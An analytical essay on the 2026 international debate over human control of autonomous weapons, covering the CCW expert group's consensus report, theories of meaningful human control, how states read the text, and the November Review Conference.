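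In 2026, the rules have shifted most towards speed. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth told commanders to weigh the danger of delay when they consider weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should review such weapons within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Slow approval can kill soldiers whose base is under drone attack, but an official with doubts now has a reason to approve the weapon, because only a rejection requires a signed explanation.

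The Pentagon has few people to teach its guidelines on responsible AI, which the directive tells weapons developers to follow. The office that helps to train staff in the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, thought it unlikely to fill the others. The auditors also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

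## The Geneva text of 2026: how states define human control

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate". In Geneva, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons looked for wording that all 128 of them could accept. Their expert group worked for three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch and adopted a report by consensus in September 2026. The report describes the weapons it covers and makes control and human judgement a condition of using them lawfully. The governments still disagree about what that condition requires.

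Much of the disagreement goes back to the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. The group started from two claims it expected most people to accept: a machine should not use force without any human control, and a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not really in control. The phrase did not settle how much control is enough in the cases between these two.

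### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a fuller account of human control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control what they do if it comes from a way of deciding that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this idea to whole systems of people, software and machines, and set two conditions for human control.

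- *Tracking*: the system responds to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, so it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and why others could justly hold that person responsible.

In a hypothetical case, tanker lorries travel a desert road at night to supply an enemy armoured brigade that is short of fuel. A colonel sends a drone to attack tankers on thirty kilometres of the road between two and four in the morning, when a curfew keeps most civilians at home. The drone recognises tankers by their shape and heat, and it has no radio link. At three o'clock, a lorry of the same shape comes down the road carrying drinking water to a refugee camp.

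The colonel has a reason to destroy fuel and a reason to spare water. The drone does not track her reasons, because it measures no difference between the two lorries and attacks both. It would also keep attacking if the brigade surrendered at half past two. She could improve the tracking without changing the software. If she learns that the water lorries run on Tuesdays and grounds the drone on those nights, almost every tanker it meets on other nights will be carrying fuel. The system that has to respond to reasons therefore includes her staff and their planning as well as the drone.

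Tracing depends on what people know. The engineer knows that the software cannot tell water from fuel, and an officer who deals with relief agencies knows about the water lorries. If the colonel has read the test report and asked that officer, the attack is traceable to the colonel. If she has done neither, it may still be traceable to her, because she was in a position to find out. This standard is stricter than the intent rule usually applied at the International Criminal Court. It narrows the responsibility gap, but only morally.

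Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. An officer who approved every tanker by the same shape and heat would add nothing to the tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also wanted the system's responsiveness to be demonstrable. That is difficult with a neural network because tests cover only the situations testers think of.

Their account is weakest on whose reasons count. The colonel wants to destroy the fuel, her government may be negotiating with the brigade's general and want no attacks until Thursday, and the lorry driver wants to live. If only the commander's intentions matter, tracking amounts to obedience, and a drone that hunted water lorries for a colonel who wanted to empty the camp would count as well controlled. But if the account includes every sound moral reason, a drone that carried out a morally wrong order would count as out of control, which is strange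 because it did exactly what its commander wanted.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio returned to the problem in *Meaningful Human Control as Reason-Responsiveness* (2020), a paper on partly self-driving cars. They arranged reasons by their distance from the act, from a driver's immediate intention to a society's laws and values. This helps designers work out whose reasons a system responds to, but not which reasons should prevail when they conflict. For weapons, the law of armed conflict can set a minimum. The system must respond to the reasons the law makes compulsory, such as the lorry driver's protection as a civilian, and, within those limits, to the commander's reasons. By this standard, a weapon could be under meaningful control even when used in a foolish war.

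### Control across the targeting cycle

The legal researcher Merel Ekelhof thought that people debating autonomous weapons looked for control in the wrong place, because armed forces exercise it through the whole targeting process and no one person has all of it. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she described how the pilot of an ordinary fighter may release a satellite-guided bomb through cloud without ever seeing the target, relying on coordinates that other people have checked, sometimes days before. If control required the person who releases the weapon to know the target, many conventional air strikes would lack human control.

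On the desert road, intelligence staff identified the brigade's need for fuel, a lawyer checked the curfew, engineers set the recognition threshold and the colonel chose the hours. Asking only what somebody could do at three o'clock would miss most of this control. But control spread across the cycle works only if each office passes what it knows to the next, and it is easy to overestimate because each office can assume that another has checked. Several American offices handled the entry for the Minab school, and an analyst had noticed years earlier that the building had changed.

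In 2026 the argument moved from control towards command. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an article published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, describes the requirement that a person approve every lethal attack as "effectively dead" because of the war in Ukraine. On this view, commanders remain responsible for the operations they order. A standard of human command would cover who set the purpose and limits of an attack and who answers for it, but not whether anyone could still intervene.

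This standard suits the colonel's mission, because she set the purpose, the road and the hours, and investigators would know whom to question. It can still be met when communications are jammed, unlike a duty to keep an abort button. But people can command things they don't understand. The commander in the Libyan example had full authority over the drone on the coast road and didn't know how often it mistook wounded men for fighters. Unless the human command standard requires commanders to find out such things, it demands less than tracing does.

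### Which weapons the text covers

The Geneva group, the CCW GGE on LAWS, had to define autonomous weapons before it could agree on how people should control them. Its December 2025 draft described a lethal autonomous weapon system as an integrated combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. According to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines*, delegations argued for two years about whether to include "identify", but paid little attention to what it means to select a target. Selection matters more because it separates an autonomous weapon from a decision-support system. Aurel Sari (2026), an international lawyer, compares the wording with other definitions, including the one in the American directive.

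A few hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch read out how delegations had understood the final version of this paragraph, number 25. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole description. Whether a weapon falls within the text depends on what it can do, not on its designers' purpose or its main function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose and function but did not adopt them.

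This differs from the American approach. In a statement to an earlier meeting, the United States (2020) gave the example of a missile that can recognise tanks. The American military classes the missile as semi-autonomous when an operator fires it at a particular tank, but the same missile can be autonomous when the operator sends it to circle over an area and find one. Under a test of capability, the missile seems to fall within the Geneva text in both cases, because it can choose a tank by itself.

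The paragraph makes an exception for weapons sent against targets that people have already picked, and delegations spent much of the last week on the wording of this exception. A weapon doesn't count as autonomous if the people planning or carrying out the attack have chosen a specific target or a "specific group of targets", such as one formation they have identified. It still counts if people define only a category, such as any tank in a valley, and the weapon selects targets within it. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript shows that Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets" because it feared the other word order would let a weapon pick individuals from a broader category. The group kept "specific group of targets", but In den Bosch stated for the record that people must have determined the group themselves.

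Ireland called the exception a loophole for a different reason, namely that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer and further a weapon flies. If there is a 10 per cent chance each hour that a civilian vehicle will join a military convoy, the chance that one has joined is under 2 per cent ten minutes after an officer identifies the convoy, and 47 per cent after six hours. The officer determined the group in both cases, so the exception could apply to both attacks. Brazil proposed adding a reference to the time and circumstances of the attack, which Ireland, Panama and Nigeria supported. In den Bosch's recorded explanation contains no time limit.

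The group also argued about the word "lethal". Some delegations, including South Korea, wanted to limit the description to weapons that use lethal force or kill people. Panama opposed this because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. The compromise kept "lethal" in the title, but under a subparagraph, a weapon still counts if it is used only to injure people or damage objects.

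### Prohibitions, human judgement and limits

The adopted report, listed by the UN's disarmament office as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026), combines prohibitions on some autonomous weapons with rules for the rest. The December draft had three main prohibitions. States could not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law. They could not use any autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires, and they could not direct one at civilians. Human Rights Watch confirms that the adopted version restricts weapons that cannot comply with the law.

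These rules add little to what already binds armed forces. The Lieber Institute makes the same judgement in its introduction to *How the UN Bought Time for the World to Understand Autonomous Weapons*, an article on the final report. The second prohibition is the most useful because it makes ignorance of a weapon's effects a reason not to use it. But it is unclear how it applies to a drone with a known error rate. The commander in the Libyan example could have anticipated only the drone's average effect, and the prohibition doesn't settle whether that is enough.

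The December draft required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that several states at the March 2026 session wanted binding language that would apply this requirement throughout a weapon's life. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript shows that In den Bosch summarised the adopted version in the week after the session. He said the text requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and then explains how people exercise them. His summary did not use the words "meaningful" or "context-appropriate".

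The American delegate also spoke of "control and human judgment". Bonnie Docherty had asked delegates to apply "human" to both words in Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement on the second day of the session. Read literally, the American phrase applies it only to judgement, and so would allow control by something other than a person. Nobody seems to have argued for that reading, and France and Italy both described the adopted text as requiring human control. Italy added that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly", which matters for the colonel because her control over her drone after take-off is entirely indirect.

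The draft's most concrete measures were limits on what a weapon may do by itself. It called on states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Only people could significantly change the mission, and they would need some way to deactivate the weapon, unless it could destroy or disable itself. Another measure would have confined these weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

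Such limits provide much of the tracking when nobody is watching. If traffic were even, drones searching 300 kilometres of road for twenty hours would meet about a hundred times as many vehicles as drones searching 30 kilometres for two hours. The colonel's staff also have a reasonable chance of learning who uses one stretch of road at night, but hardly any chance of learning who uses the whole network.

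Docherty's statement shows that the limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks were still in the draft on 1 September. It is less clear to what extent the group adopted them four days later. In den Bosch referred to "relevant measures" without listing them. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control, and the missing elements France listed included limits on a system's power to change its own mission.

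The December draft also contained the principle that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which the parties had first endorsed in 2019. It would have had states investigate and report incidents that might have been unlawful. The adopted report has a part on responsibility and accountability, but France thought the group still had to work out how to put accountability into practice. Under the principle, a ministry can't blame the drone for the lorry driver's death, but whether it must find out why he died depends on that unfinished work and on each state's existing duties.

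### What the group removed

The last cuts came late and removed several provisions that earlier drafts had kept. On Friday 4 September, In den Bosch suggested that the delegates "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. They finished in the early hours of Saturday, although the official date is still Friday.

| Missing from the final version | Who reported the omission |
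|---|---|
| References to the design and development of weapons | Human Rights Watch |
| International law other than humanitarian law | Human Rights Watch |
| Ethical considerations | Human Rights Watch, Panama |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | Human Rights Watch |
| A duty not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot be used lawfully | In den Bosch |
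| Legal reviews of modified systems | France, United States |

Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text by insisting on changes. Austria didn't name anyone but complained of fundamental changes "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute". The American delegate said the group ran out of time to agree on some issues, such as when a modified weapon needs a new legal review.

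In den Bosch had removed the paragraph on manufacture and transfer himself the day before. According to a United Nations transcript of that meeting, some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language. He thought "should" was no better because it might make existing duties look optional, so he left the matter for possible later negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the decision, and Armenia wanted the text to address transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the intended recipient. This was a practical concern, since the Kargu-2 had reached Libya in breach of an arms embargo.

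The loss of explainability and traceability could matter more for accountability. If nobody can reconstruct why a drone attacked a lorry, it is harder to establish whether the colonel could have foreseen the attack. Some delegations reasonably objected that these terms have no settled meaning in humanitarian law. A narrower duty to keep launch records could have avoided that difficulty, and such records would have helped investigators in Libya.

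### How governments read the same words

Türkiye explained its reading of the text in the most detail, a few hours before the group adopted it. Its delegate said that the elements created no new obligations and that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard. Under this reading, the text did not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, and a weapon could act by itself within a mission that a person had authorised beforehand, including to navigate and protect itself.

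Türkiye read "must" throughout the text as describing only duties that a state already has. On that reading, the word covers fewer duties for a state that has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out the rules on proportionality and precautions in detail. Türkiye, the United States and Israel have not joined it. Customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, includes most of these rules, but Türkiye expressly declined to treat the report's wording as evidence of custom. It also wanted no duty to share source code or training data. Türkiye has an industry to protect too, since its state-owned company STM makes the Kargu-2.

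Russia agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but said that states should decide its forms and methods themselves. Austria said that humans must always remain in control and warned against a "myriad of national approaches". India called the elements a balanced foundation but did not want rules that stigmatise new technology. Panama stressed that the elements were not binding and that nobody could use them to weaken existing law.

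Türkiye, Russia and Austria all joined the consensus without having to agree on whether a mission like the colonel's drone attack is acceptable. Her mission looks acceptable under Türkiye's reading, since she authorised its limits before take-off. Russia would leave the question to her own government. Austria might object that nobody could stop the attack at three o'clock, although it could also accept the limits on time and area as a form of control.

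The report still rules out the position that an army may use these weapons with no human control or judgement, and an officer who wants to refuse a badly planned mission can quote it. States have also accepted a fairly broad description of the weapons, which makes it harder for a ministry to choose a definition that excludes all of its own weapons. But until governments agree on how to judge a particular mission, each can approve its own practice.

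### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the convention's Review Conference, which ended early on Saturday 21 November after five days of talks. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report, says about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so any one of those three could have blocked the proposal.

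The parties agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The expert group has two years to develop it and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol. The group must also work out which weapons to prohibit and which only to regulate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open", Anews reports. Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

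Russia had explained its opposition in September. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, said that existing law applies to these weapons, and expected them to reduce the harm war does to civilians. The American delegation, which was less categorical, said that an instrument would require more detailed legal and technical work. It proposed a multi-year mandate with more sessions each year, specialised subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice.

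The American argument has some merit, since the group had just failed to agree on modified weapons. But states can settle such details during negotiations, and Austria warned that another round of discussion would not resolve them. Existing law applies, as Russia says, but Türkiye, Russia and Austria derive different duties from it. A treaty could narrow those differences in a way that repeating the law can't.

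Campaigners and the Red Cross were disappointed, and Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. By the end of the September session there were 76, including 70 parties. That was a majority of the convention's 128 parties, but supporters needed consensus. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that humans can't meaningfully control. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals could increasingly obtain weapons that target people unless states prohibit them, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

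The Red Cross committee (ICRC, 2026) wants to go further than the adopted text by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to military objectives "by nature". That category includes tanks but not objects that become targets only through their use, such as the furniture warehouse or a civilian lorry carrying army fuel. The colonel could then send her drone against tanks but probably not against the fuel tankers, so she would lose a useful attack. But the rule would reduce the problem Ireland raised, because a tank would still be a military objective by nature six hours later, even if its crew may have surrendered by then.

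Supporters of a treaty could try another forum. The UN General Assembly doesn't need consensus, and in October 163 states in one of its committees backed a resolution calling for negotiations. States went outside the convention to write the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, after talks within it had produced less than they wanted. The United States, Russia and Israel have joined neither treaty, and they would probably stay out of one on autonomous weapons too. Russia and India have warned against parallel talks, and so has South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate. A stricter treaty might still influence arms sales and the policies of its members' allies, but it would not bind the states that can develop these weapons fastest.

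### Would approving a machine-made list count?

An army could combine targeting software and drones in one system. The software would find and rank buildings, an officer would approve 400 of them at 72 seconds each, as in the warehouse example, and drones would attack those buildings.

On the most natural reading, this system falls outside the Geneva text because a person intervenes before each attack. Neither the December draft's definition nor In den Bosch's explanation of the final one sets a minimum for what that person must know or check. Lavender is more clearly outside the text, because it was not part of a weapon and the 20 seconds the officer B. spent on each name would count as human intervention.

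The capability test could change whether the text covers the combined system. If the army can switch off the approval step in the settings, the system is capable of attacking without it. By In den Bosch's explanation, the system would then fall within the text even while officers approve every target, but it would fall outside if the manufacturer had made approval compulsory. Two armies could bomb the same building after the same 72-second review, and the text would apply only to the one that could switch approval off, even if it had never done so.

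A second difficulty arises if the officer approves the whole list at once and the drones divide the buildings among themselves. The exception applies to a specific group of targets that people have determined. The army would argue that the officer determined the group by approving it. A critic could reply that the software determined it and the officer only agreed. In den Bosch distinguished a group chosen by people from a category within which the weapon chooses, but he did not mention a group that other software has put together. The army's reading is probably easier to defend, since officers have always approved lists that their staff prepared. However, a staff officer can explain why a building is on the list, and the software may not be able to.

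*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, 2025) warned that a focus on autonomous weapons could leave out other risky systems, such as decision-support software. This software may not qualify as an autonomous weapon because humans remain in charge, yet its use may greatly increase civilian deaths. Governments can answer that the group's mandate covered only autonomous weapons and that humanitarian law applies to every attack anyway. A text that included targeting software might also have lost the consensus, since many armed forces already use such software.

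Tracking and tracing apply whether or not the machine is part of a weapon. For the 400 buildings, tracking requires that a building would leave the list if the lorries outside carried flour instead of shells. Tracing requires that someone who designed or used the system was in a position to understand how often it would wrongly keep such a building on the list. A 72-second look at a picture does little to ensure either. On a night when the colonel has read the test report and confirmed that no water lorries are due, her drone is under better human control than those 400 approved strikes, although nobody can call it back. Yet the Geneva text covers the drone and probably not the system that prepared the strikes.
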